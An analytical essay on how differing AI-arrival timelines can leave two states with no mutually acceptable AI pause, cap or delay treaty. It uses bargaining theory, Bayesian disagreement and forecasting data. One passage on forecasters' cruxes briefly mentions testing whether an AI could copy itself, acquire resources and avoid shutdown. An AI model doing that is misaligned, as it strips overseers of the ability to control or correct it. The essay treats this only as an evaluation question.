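# How different AI timelines can leave states with no agreement that both prefer

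## What are timeline priors and the zone of possible agreement?

Under an international agreement to limit artificial intelligence (AI), states would give something up now for protection against a technology that does not fully exist yet. How much a state values that protection depends partly on when it expects the technology to arrive, which AI researchers call its *timeline*. Governments can have very different timelines. Negotiation analysis and the theory of international bargaining are both relevant to whether these differences can rule out an agreement altogether. Negotiation analysts study whether a deal exists that all parties would accept, and scholars of international bargaining have long asked why states miss settlements that would leave all of them better off.

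Two hypothetical states, A and B, both run advanced AI programs, and their officials read the same reports on AI progress. A expects transformative AI in about three years and B in about twenty. A mediator proposes that both halt frontier development for five years. The halt would cover the period in which A expects the decisive events to happen, but it would end long before B thinks anything decisive is likely. Whether the two can agree depends on what each expects to happen if they don't sign.

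### Timelines, priors and posteriors

*Transformative AI* means AI that changes the economy or the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did. The comparison comes from a 2016 definition by Holden Karnofsky, which *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) quotes: AI that brings a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution." The same paper also gives a stricter definition, under which unaided machines perform every economically valuable task better than humans. The looser definition is more useful for a negotiation between states, because AI could overturn a military balance well before it outperformed humans at every task.

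A timeline is a probability distribution over the date when transformative AI arrives. "A expects it in three years" is shorthand for a distribution centered around that date. A *short* timeline puts most of the probability within the next few years, and a *long* one puts most of it decades away.

Published forecasts differ by about as much as A and B do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) surveys forecasts of a neighboring milestone, artificial general intelligence, which it defines by performance on measurable tasks rather than economic effect. In early 2026, prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power gave central estimates in the 2030s. The latest large expert survey gave a median of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", thirteen years earlier than the median in a survey from the year before. Some of this spread comes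 from different definitions, so it overstates how much forecasters disagree about dates.

A state's *timeline prior* is its belief about the date before it takes the shared information into account. Its *posterior* is its belief afterwards. Under Bayes' rule, the posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

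Suppose government A assigns a probability of 80 percent, or odds of 4 to 1, to the hypothesis that transformative AI will arrive within five years if nobody restrains it, and government B assigns it 10 percent, or 1 to 9. A report then shows AI agents finishing engineering projects that few people thought they could manage this year. Both governments agree that this result is twice as probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A's odds rise to 8 to 1, or 89 percent, and B's rise to 2 to 9, or 18 percent. Both governments updated their odds correctly and by the same factor, but the gap between their probabilities grew from 70 to about 71 percentage points.

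A's odds are 36 times B's both before and after the report. Evidence that both interpret in the same way can't change that ratio. Enough of it would still bring their percentages together, because both would approach certainty, but B would need four independent reports of this strength to get past even odds. Those reports may not arrive in time for a treaty that has to come before transformative AI.

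Economists often rule out this situation by assuming a *common prior*, meaning that the parties would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. People disagree about whether this assumption is reasonable for governments, but Bayes' rule doesn't require it.

### No-deal value and the zone

*Is a Nuclear Deal with Iran Possible?* (Sebenius and Singh, 2012) uses a house sale to show how negotiation analysts judge whether a deal is possible. In the example, a buyer will pay at most $400,000. If the owner already has a credible offer of $500,000, no amount of skill will produce a sale. If the owner's other offer is $375,000, any price between $375,000 and $400,000 suits both.

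That interval is the *zone of possible agreement* ("the zone" for short), the set of terms that every party prefers to its no-deal value. A party's *no-deal value* is what it expects to get, by its own beliefs, if the talks produce no agreement. *BATNAs in Negotiation* (Sebenius, 2017) cites Howard Raiffa's *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982) and *The Manager as Negotiator* (1986), by David Lax and Sebenius, for the framework. BATNA stands for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", a phrase from *Getting to Yes*. As Rowe points out in *More Terms in Negotiation*, the distance between the two parties' limits can also be negative, and then they don't settle unless one of the limits moves. In the first version of the house sale, that distance is minus $100,000.

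The no-deal value is much harder to know for a treaty than for a house sale. The house owner has a rival offer in hand, whereas a state that turns down an AI agreement has only a forecast of what will follow. According to Sebenius, the least a party should accept is the expected value of what it would do if it refused the deal. He also warns that refusing may not free a party from the other side, because many negotiators remain tied to each other after talks fail. This is surely the normal case for AI, since A and B would keep developing it alongside each other and might well negotiate again. A's estimate of its no-deal value therefore depends on guesses about how B will act, which of them will reach advanced AI first, and what the technology will do and when.

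If timing is the only uncertainty, the calculation is a weighted average:

no-deal value = p × (value if transformative AI comes within five years) + (1 − p) × (value if it comes later)

Here p is the state's own posterior. Suppose both states think that they would each lose 100 units if an uncontrolled arrival came within five years, and nothing if it came later, because they would be ready for it. Then the no-deal value is −89 for A and −18 for B. They disagree only about the date, but A would prefer a deal that removed the early danger at a loss of 50 units to each state, and B would prefer no deal. Different payoffs can reverse the effect of a short timeline. A state that expected to win the race would count an early arrival as a gain, so a short timeline would make it less willing to sign.

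Each party's decision depends on how it believes it would fare without a deal, even if that belief is wrong. Sebenius and Singh give the examples of a litigant so sure of winning in court that no settlement looks attractive, and a firm that thinks it can break a strike quickly and at little cost. They also apply the framework to the talks over Iran's nuclear program. On mainstream assumptions, they judged, the Iranian regime saw its no-deal options as better than any nuclear agreement, at least through the summer of 2012. If so, a different format or cleverer tactics would not have helped.

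Such estimates are rough, and treating a government as one actor is a simplification. For example, Iranian negotiators in Vienna appeared to accept a nuclear fuel swap in October 2009, but leaders in Tehran then blocked it. Likewise, ministries, legislators and companies within A or B may have quite different timelines.

Whether the zone is empty also depends on which terms the states can offer. A *pause* is a halt to frontier AI development that starts immediately and lasts for an agreed time. A *cap* is a limit that binds only when AI reaches a stated level of capability or computing power. A *delay* is an agreement to postpone or slow development over a later period. States can add a *side payment*, something of value outside the AI terms that one state gives another to win its consent. They can also write *conditional terms*, obligations that depend on a later event both sides can observe.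 These terms burden states in different years, so states with different timelines will tend to rank them differently.

### Three causes of failed bargaining

Much of the theory of war concerns why talks can fail even when the zone is not empty. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight when a settlement could have spared them the costs of war. In his example, two parties can divide $100 peacefully, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. The cost of war creates this range of acceptable bargains.

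One reason states might fail to reach an agreement within the range is *hidden information*. Leaders know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals don't, and they have a motive to bluff to get better terms. For example, a government might exaggerate its technical lead in AI or hide how badly it wants a pause.

A second cause is that the parties cannot trust each other's promises, which political scientists call a *commitment problem*. Both states would prefer the bargain to a fight, but at least one would later have an incentive to break it. A state that stops its training runs has to worry that the other will restart in secret. Fearon also considers issues that cannot be divided, such as who sits on a throne, but finds this explanation less convincing because states can usually make side payments or link one issue to another. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility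 is itself a commitment problem.

The remaining cause, and the one that timeline priors raise, is *openly different beliefs*. If each side in the $100 example is certain it would win, fighting is worth $80 to each, and no division of $100 gives both $80. This is an extreme case of *mutual optimism*, in which each side expects to do well without a deal, though they cannot both be right.

Fearon accepts the arithmetic but doubts that fully rational states could reach this position through open disagreement. Following the game theorist John Harsanyi, he holds that rational agents with the same information should have the same beliefs. Conflicting estimates must then come from private information, which is the first cause. Fearon finds it entirely plausible that analysts in two capitals could study the same facts and reach different conclusions because the world is complicated, but he classes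 this as bounded rationality.

Smith and Stam (2006) defend a model in which two nations start with different priors about who would win a war, and these differing beliefs are one of the fundamental potential causes of war. They were replying to Fey and Ramsay (2005), who concede in *The Common Priors Assumption* that such models can be mathematically consistent but reject the case for abandoning common priors.

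States can still disagree about AI timelines after they share all their information. Suppose A and B opened every file and data center to each other, and inspectors would catch any violation at once. That would deal with hidden information and most of the trust problem. But if A's estimate were still 89 percent and B's still 18, their valuations would be as far apart as before.

Fearon's result may also help less with an AI pause than with war, because it depends on peace being cheaper than fighting. Slantchev (2014) notes in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lectures on the same theory, that when peace itself is expensive because each side has to keep paying for the armed forces that sustain it, there might be no range of acceptable bargains. Similarly, states that sign an AI pause give up whatever the halted systems would have produced, and a state with a long timeline may see little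 danger that would justify that loss.

Open disagreement doesn't always prevent agreement permanently. *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz 2011) reviews models in which optimistic negotiators hold out until just before a deadline, or hold out because they expect the other side to learn something that will persuade it. These delays can be harmful, and both sides can know that from the start. But persistent optimism alone does not cause a long delay in these models. Different timelines therefore empty the zone of possible agreement only if the difference is large enough and of the right kind.

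### Proposals that assume similar beliefs

People who design AI agreements can avoid the problem by assuming that the signatories already think alike. The clearest example is *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026), a workshop paper about how such an agreement should end. The proposed agreement is between the NATO members and China, and it mainly limits the computing power that developers may use to train an AI. It is a cap because development continues below the limit. Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

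Finke notes that one could model the most important states as rational actors with numerical beliefs about the risks and benefits of AI and their chances of developing it first. "For the sake of simplicity", he gives a qualitative account instead and makes two assumptions. The signatories treat the risk from AI as comparable to the risk of nuclear war in the 1960s, and they have similar beliefs about the economic benefits of unrestricted development, namely a substantial and lasting rise in growth rates. To support the first assumption, Finke points to a statement on AI risk signed by leading figures from both the United States and China, and argues that states willing to negotiate a limit at all would probably share this view of the risk.

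That last argument is reasonable for Finke's question of how an agreement should end. But we can't use it to determine whether A and B would enter one, because it considers only states that would. Neither assumption includes a date. A and B could both expect AI to raise growth enormously and both fear it as much as nuclear war, yet disagree about whether any of this will happen within the five years.

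Finke does not keep to this assumption throughout the paper. In the conclusion, Finke expects some signatories to hold stronger beliefs about AI risk than others, and so wants the parties themselves, not the new organization alone, to approve the conditions for relaxing the limit. Finke also predicts that American and Chinese experts surveyed now would give many contradictory answers, but that their beliefs should converge as the risks become more apparent. That convergence could come too late to help a state like A.

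*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) addresses the gap more directly. It considers the problem that the United States and China are not worried enough about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to agree to a halt, and it proposes an agreement that states could implement in stages. It also argues that uncertainty about where the dangerous thresholds lie is a reason to set conservative limits early, and it advises world leaders to weigh the risks and benefits of pauses of different lengths. A and B could both follow that advice carefully and still choose different lengths.

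## Can states that share their information still disagree about timelines?

A and B, at 89 and 18 percent after reading the same report, seem to violate a theorem. Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are *common knowledge*, those posteriors are equal. Common knowledge is a strong condition. It means that both people know the fact, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. But the theorem requires common knowledge only of their probabilities, so they don't have to show each other any evidence.

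### Why the theorem holds

Suppose A and B both start with a 50 percent estimate that transformative AI will arrive early, meaning within five years. Each runs one secret test, independent of the other's. A positive result has a probability of two thirds if arrival will be early and one third if it won't. A gets a positive result and moves to 67 percent, while B gets a negative one and moves to 33 percent. They then announce only these two numbers. A can work out from B's 33 percent that B's result was negative, which brings A back to 50 percent. B can likewise work out that A's result was positive and also returns to 50 percent, so they agree without either having seen the other's test result.

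The general proof is short. Let M be the set of situations that common knowledge leaves open. A's private information divides M into cells, and A knows which cell contains the true situation. If it is common knowledge that A's probability of early arrival is q, then it must be q in every cell of M, because otherwise common knowledge would leave open that A held some other number. The probability of early arrival given M is an average over those cells:

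P(early | M) = Σ P(early | cell) × P(cell | M) = q

B's information divides M into different cells, but the same reasoning gives P(early | M) = r, where r is B's probability. A and B share the prior P, so q = r.

The last step fails when the states have separate priors, because A's prior gives q, B's prior gives r, and nothing forces q and r to be equal. If the example uses the earlier priors of 80 percent for A and 10 percent for B, A's good result moves it to 89 percent, and B's bad result moves it to about 5 percent. If each knows the other's prior, each can still infer the other's test result from the announcement. The two results cancel out, so A returns to 80 percent and B to 10. Both know that they have now pooled all their information, but they are still 70 percentage points apart.

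### The dispute over common priors

The theorem's relevance to A and B therefore depends on whether governments should have a common prior. Stephen Morris's *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995) discusses an argument that uses the theorem against this assumption. Apparently rational people disagree in public all the time, and if a common prior would make that impossible, perhaps they don't have one.

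It is also unclear where a common prior would come from. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) cites Faruk Gul, who questioned whether assuming one makes sense when there was never a time before the parties had learned anything. Governments seem to be in this situation. Their officials bring different training and institutional memories to the first briefing on AI, and they never shared a view before acquiring them.

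The main objection to assuming different priors is that a theorist who can choose each party's prior freely can explain almost any war or failed negotiation afterwards. This helps explain why Fey and Ramsay called the different priors in Smith and Stam's model of war an unnecessary departure from convention. Smith and Stam replied that the departure was useful for studying how rational actors with divergent beliefs might settle their disagreements through war.

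A and B may start from different priors about AI, so they could still disagree about timelines after sharing their information. But someone could blame any failed talks on different timelines, so that explanation needs evidence from outside the talks that informed people still disagree.

### Why more evidence may not help

Many economists defend the common prior by arguing that experience creates it. Two people may start with very different beliefs, but if they watch the same evidence for long enough, it should outweigh those initial beliefs. Acemoglu and colleagues show that this defense depends on both people being certain how to interpret the evidence.

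Their example has two possible states of the world. Call them a fast world, in which transformative AI is near, and a slow world, in which it isn't. Two observers with different priors watch the same public sequence of signals, each either positive or negative. In the standard version, both know exactly how informative the signals are. Suppose 70 percent of signals are positive in the fast world and 30 percent in the slow world. If 60 of the first 100 signals are positive, the likelihood ratio in favor of the fast world is

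(0.7 / 0.3)^(60 − 40) ≈ 23 million

B would no longer hold odds of 1 to 9 after that. If the sequence continues at this rate, both observers become certain they are in the fast world.

A long-run rate of 60 percent fits neither world, since one should produce 70 percent and the other 30. The observers attribute the mismatch to chance no matter how long the sequence gets, and never consider whether they have misunderstood the signals. The paper compares this to a search for a covert nuclear weapons program. Finding nuclear residue at three sites would be strong evidence of a program, but finding it everywhere in the country would make people suspect the measurements.

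Acemoglu and colleagues therefore let each observer keep a small probability that the signals carry no information, and let the observers differ slightly about what informative signals would look like. Suppose A expects a rate very close to 70 percent in the fast world and 30 percent in the slow one, while B expects rates very close to 75 and 25 percent. If the long-run rate turns out to be 70 percent, A becomes almost certain that the world is fast. B sees a rate that matches neither of its expectations, so it concludes that the signals were uninformative and returns to its prior. If the rate is 75 percent, B becomes almost certain that the world is fast and A returns to its prior. With priors of one third and two thirds, the observers' final beliefs differ by at least about a third whatever the rate is. Each also expects this disagreement from the beginning, because each is nearly sure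 that only it will learn the truth.

An earlier version of the work, *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, adds that seeing the same sequence of signals can make two people disagree more.

Whether a small doubt about the evidence produces lasting disagreement depends on how much probability the observers assign to surprising rates. Agreement survives if that probability falls off quickly, as in a normal distribution, but can fail if it falls off slowly, as in a Pareto distribution. When the doubt is small, the observers' beliefs stay close together for long periods in the middle of the sequence, before finer details of the record divide them. Negotiators have a few years, not an infinite sequence, so A and B might happen to negotiate during such a period.

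Another difference is that the model's observers never see the true state, whereas A and B will eventually learn the date transformative AI arrives, though too late to agree on a treaty.

### Benchmark scores as signals

People can read AI *benchmarks*, the standard sets of tasks on which researchers score AI systems, in different ways. Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 40 percent at the end of 2025 to 94 percent by September 2026. One reader takes this as rapid progress towards transformative AI. Another concludes that such tests measure something other than the ability to change an economy. The second reader can point out that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. Todd accepts this, and most forecasters had predicted it. As systems reach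 the top of one benchmark after another, this reader may trust benchmarks less, much as the inspectors would come to doubt their instruments.

The two readers might expect the same future scores and still disagree about timelines. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that people can make identical predictions about the next signals while disagreeing about the underlying state of the world. Something similar appears in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which compares a survey's forecasts with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the outcome was 40.7 percent. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the median was 60 percent and the outcome was 72.6 percent. Forecasters with long timelines did not necessarily expect slower gains on benchmarks. Agreeing on next year's scores might therefore do little to bring A's and B's timelines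 closer.

States with the same information often disagree about timelines because they hold different views of history. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society are fundamentally philosophical disagreements about technological change, which technical knowledge alone can't settle. The three points of dispute they identify are whether non-biological intelligence is possible, what time frame is appropriate for predictions, and what path technology follows in the long run.

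The same curve can support two conclusions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that any single technology grows fast and then levels off, but he argues that each technology builds on the ones before it, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. He would therefore treat a slowdown in one method as weak evidence about the overall trend, whereas a skeptic may see it as the expected plateau. The skeptic can also cite the historian Henry Adams, who in the 1900s extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and predicted that progress would approach "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

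People can share the same information, and even the same model of AI development, and still weigh the evidence differently. The forecasters who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, share such a model. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), each of them assigns their own weights to three methods of estimating when AI will automate coding, and no test result determines what those weights should be.

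### Forecasters who exchanged arguments

Studies of forecasters offer some of the best evidence that informed disagreement can last, because the participants had no treaty to negotiate and no state secrets to protect. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were either experts in a relevant field or *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They could try to persuade one another, but large differences remained. Participants estimated when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance by 2030 and a 20.5 percent chance by 2050. AI experts gave it 9 and 46 percent, though only five of them answered.

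The institute then brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI in April and May 2023 for an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described the project in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* in March 2024. The concerned participants, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 at 20 percent. The skeptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. The two groups' odds differed by a factor of about 200, compared with 36 for A and B.

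The participants read and discussed each other's arguments, but neither group moved much towards the other. They also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the longer-term risk. One of the best cruxes was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap between the groups. So they expected to go on disagreeing after the events of the next few years, and little of their disagreement came from different forecasts of those events.

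When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of severe harms, including a collapse in population or well-being, the skeptics' median estimate was 30 percent and the concerned group's was 40 percent. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe over such a long period. Some of the dispute was apparently about timing, although the wider definition of harm must also explain some of the narrowing of the gap between the groups.

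The collaboration shows that a disagreement can persist through weeks of honest effort by people who understand the other side's case. It isn't evidence of how common such disagreements are, because the organizers chose the 22 participants for their disagreement.

### Who was right, and have the groups converged?

Some of the tournament's questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than domain experts. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and domain experts 24.6 percent. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance,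 and domain experts 8.6 percent.

Todd's review, published in October 2026, scores forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress and ranks the groups in a similar way. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that events the leaders expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. Todd had been more bullish than most, but had given this only a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

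This record favors the people who expected fast progress, but it doesn't settle which timeline is right. Most of the misses concern benchmarks, revenue and mathematics, while forecasts of small economic effects have held up so far. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-run questions also had almost no correlation with their views of long-run risks. B's officials therefore couldn't clearly tell from the scores which forecasters to trust about the 2040s.

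The institute has since set up a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys that track what each group believes and why. In April and May 2026, the panel again answered a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's impact by 2040. On the scale used, level 7 is a "technology of the decade" and level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. The table gives the mean level each group expected, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

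| Group | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Over nine months, the gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17, while the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81.

In the same survey, experts and superforecasters forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, defined as a commercially available system that outperforms strong professionals at almost all non-physical work and costs at most five times as much. The median forecast in each group was an 80 percent chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Halving the 80 percent gives each group roughly a 40 percent chance by its median year, around mid-century. In 2022, superforecasters saw about half that chance of Bostrom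 affirming by 2050 that AGI exists. The two questions aren't the same, but superforecasters do seem to have moved a long way. They now expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability by 2028, earlier than experts (2030) and the public (2037) do.

Forecasts of harm show a similar pattern. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 percent, and the public 35 percent.

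So evidence did bring two well-informed groups together within about four years. This supports the learning argument and is a reason not to treat A's and B's positions as fixed. But group medians can converge while individuals stay apart. After the same nine months of AI news, 15 percent of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the question about impact both times had raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11 percent had lowered it by more than one level. And since one government's beliefs may resemble those of the experts while another's resemble those of the public, convergence among specialists doesn't guarantee convergence between governments.

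### Bias, secrets and bargaining posture

Some economists would say that none of this shows a reasonable difference in priors. *Are Disagreements Honest?*, by Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, argues that someone's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows, so an honest truth-seeker should take it seriously (presented in Econlib 2015). Cowen and Hanson suspect that people who knowingly disagree usually do so because they assume that they reason better than others. Suppose officials in A got their short timeline from the advisers who happened to be in the room, and officials in B got their long one from different advisers, also there by chance. It is hard to see why A should trust its own timeline over B's.

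This is a serious objection to holding a prior with complete confidence. But it only gives A a reason to move towards B and doesn't establish how far A should move, and an outside observer can't detect bias from the disagreement alone. The political scientist John Bullock argues that disagreement between partisan voters is never clear evidence of bias, because even people who follow Bayes' rule perfectly may not reach agreement as they learn.

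How a government revises its forecast is more informative. Before a test, its analysts could write down how far each possible result should move their forecast. If they then explain away the results they dislike, the problem is bias rather than their prior. Repeated revisions in the same direction are also suspicious, since a forecaster who expects to move towards shorter timelines next year should move now. Forecasters have long underestimated AI, which looks bad by this standard, but progress on different benchmarks has common causes, so a single mistake can produce many misses. Todd explains his own errors by saying that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the recent acceleration would last, and he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. The tournament's forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general, since they overestimated progress on green hydrogen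 and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

Sharing information should narrow a disagreement that comes from hidden information. If A has a short timeline because it has seen secret test results, then showing them to B should shorten B's timeline too. The two states could check this by jointly testing the same AI systems. Any remaining gap would have to come from their priors or from different readings of the tests, as it apparently did among the 22 forecasters. But no government can prove it has disclosed everything, so B may always wonder whether A is holding back its most important result.

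A government might also misstate its timeline to get better terms. B could say it expects nothing for twenty years so that A will offer more for a pause. Forecasts that B's agencies made before the talks would be better evidence of its beliefs than anything its diplomats say during them. B's spending would also be evidence, particularly spending on projects that make sense only if transformative AI comes soon. Large purchases of computer chips would be ambiguous, because a country with a long timeline might want them for ordinary commercial reasons.

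A more direct test is to offer B an obligation that would bind only if AI reached a specified level within five years. If B really thinks this is unlikely, it should expect to give up little by accepting. A refusal would raise doubts about whether B believes its twenty-year forecast, although B might also refuse because it didn't trust A to judge fairly whether AI had reached that level.

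## How do timelines change what a pause, a cap or a delay is worth to one state?

A long timeline makes some terms easier for B to accept and others harder. B expects to give up little under an obligation that binds only if AI advances quickly, but a five-year halt starting tomorrow would deprive it of five years of frontier development whatever happened. A simple model of one state's choice shows how large the difference can be, using illustrative numbers that don't come from any published estimate.

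In the model, transformative AI has the same chance of arriving in each year until it arrives. The yearly rate r follows from the state's median date:

r = ln 2 / median

P(arrival within t years) = 1 − e^(−rt)

A's median is three years away, which gives a rate of 0.231 a year, so A puts the chance of arrival within five years at 69 percent. B's median is twenty years away, which gives a rate of 0.035 a year and a chance of 16 percent. The earlier example used assumed priors of 89 and 18 percent, so its figure for B is close to this one but its figure for A is much higher. Each value below is a deal's value to a state minus the value to that state of having no deal, so the state rejects any deal with a negative value.

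### A pause that starts now

Suppose a pause lasts D years and costs the state k in each of them, mostly in economic and scientific gains that it forgoes. If transformative AI would otherwise have arrived during those years, the pause gives the state time to prepare, which is worth b. Then

value of a pause = b × (1 − e^(−rD)) − kD

Let b be 100 and k be 6 for both states, so that they disagree only about dates. Each state gives up 30 under a five-year pause. A expects a benefit of 68.5, for a net gain of 38.5, while B expects a benefit of 15.9, for a net loss of 14.1.

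| Length of pause | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | +14.6 | −2.6 |
| 5 years | +38.5 | −14.1 |
| 10 years | +30.1 | −30.7 |
| 20 years | −21.0 | −70.0 |

A does best with a pause of just under six years and would refuse one longer than about 16. B refuses even a one-year pause, and a mediator couldn't win B over by proposing a shorter one. Because 1 − e^(−rD) is always smaller than rD, the value of a pause is always below (br − k) × D. If r is less than k/b, this bound is negative, so a pause of any length has negative value. With k/b at 0.06, the threshold is a median of ln 2 / 0.06, or about 11.6 years. A state rejects every pause if its median is later than this, but would accept at least a short one if its median is earlier.

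This critical median is proportional to b/k, so if both states thought preparation was worth twice as much, it would double to about 23 years, and B would narrowly accept the five-year pause, at +1.8. A may also think it loses more than B with each year of waiting, because it expects the halted systems to be much more powerful than B does. A would reject the five-year pause if it lost more than 13.7 a year, over twice the assumed figure.

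### A cap that binds on arrival

Suppose that a cap starts to bind when transformative AI arrives, and that from then on it is worth a net n to the state, after subtracting the development the state gives up. The state discounts future gains at a rate ρ and pays v for verification now, because inspectors need their equipment and access before the limit binds. Then

value of a cap = n × r / (r + ρ) − v

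The fraction r / (r + ρ) is the present value of one unit received on arrival, averaged over all possible arrival dates. At a discount rate of 5 percent, it is 0.82 for A and 0.41 for B. If n is 20 and verification costs 10, the cap is worth +6.4 to A and −1.8 to B. If verification costs 5, the cap is worth +11.4 to A and +3.2 to B, so both states prefer it to no deal.

B's long timeline shrinks the cap's benefits and its later costs by the same proportion, so it can't make a good cap bad for B by itself. It can do so only in combination with the up-front cost of verification, which doesn't shrink. If verification costs 10, B is better off without the cap once its median timeline exceeds about 14 years, and halving that cost to 5 raises the threshold to about 42 years. Lowering the cost of verification could therefore do more to win B over than new evidence about timelines.

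This depends on n being positive, which it might not be for a state that expected to win the race.

### A delay with fixed dates

States could also agree now to halt development in a later period, such as nine to 14 years from now, or roughly 2035 to 2040. The chance that transformative AI would arrive in that window is e^(−9r) − e^(−14r), which is about 9 percent for A and 12 percent for B. Both may think the delay is badly timed. A may think it comes too late, because A sees a seven in eight chance that transformative AI will have arrived before the delay begins, while B may think it comes too early, given a 62 percent chance that transformative AI still won't have arrived when the delay ends.

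If both states had to observe the delay even after transformative AI had arrived, it would be worth about −21 to A and −18 to B at the earlier costs. B, the long-timeline state, would dislike it slightly less than A, although A values an immediate pause more than B does. If the obligation lapsed once transformative AI had arrived, the delay would be worth +4.8 to A, an eighth of what a five-year pause starting now is worth to it, and −10.3 to B.

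Assuming a constant rate exaggerates the problem, because it spreads each state's probability over many years. Even with a median of about eight years, which puts the most probability in this window, only 16 percent falls inside it. A government whose forecasts clustered tightly around 2037 would value the delay much more.

### Compute limits that act as a pause

The strictest of the main proposals is formally a cap but would work as a pause. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published it in November 2025, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (individual arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Several models had already passed the upper limit when the proposal came out, including the Chinese model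 DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. So frontier developers would have to stop scaling up on the day the agreement took effect.

The limit on computing power would also become less effective over time if nothing else changed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after five years a training run at the limit could match one that would take over 200 times as much computing today. They therefore want to ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence, though they admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. To check that the limits are followed, governments would track down existing chips and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s were worth about $500,000 in 2025.

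The halt could last decades and would end only under conditions such as a years-long record of solving problems in *alignment*, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. In the illustrative model, even A rejects a fixed twenty-year pause, so a short timeline can't justify these terms by itself. Scher and colleagues justify them by the size of the danger, and regard even a 10 percent chance of human extinction as unacceptable. If b were 1,000 instead of 100, the critical median would be about 116 years, and a twenty-year pause would be worth +870 to A and +380 to B. People who fear AI this much can therefore agree on a halt even if their timelines differ.

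The proposal limits the yearly losses by leaving existing AI in use and exempting specialized systems such as self-driving cars. It still lists considerable drawbacks, including lost benefits from more capable AI, losses for industry and financial markets, and leaks of sensitive information through inspections. Another drawback, which China wouldn't share, is that the United States would give up its technological lead.

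### Plan A and its pause in the mid-2030s

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), a scenario by the group behind *AI 2027*, recommends a "Plan A" whose terms resemble a pause, a cap and a delay at different stages. In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to the news summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), AI scales up rapidly under joint regulation in the early 2030s. Development then pauses in the mid-2030s, with models at the level of human geniuses, so that researchers can work on alignment. After that, millions of these AIs go into use.

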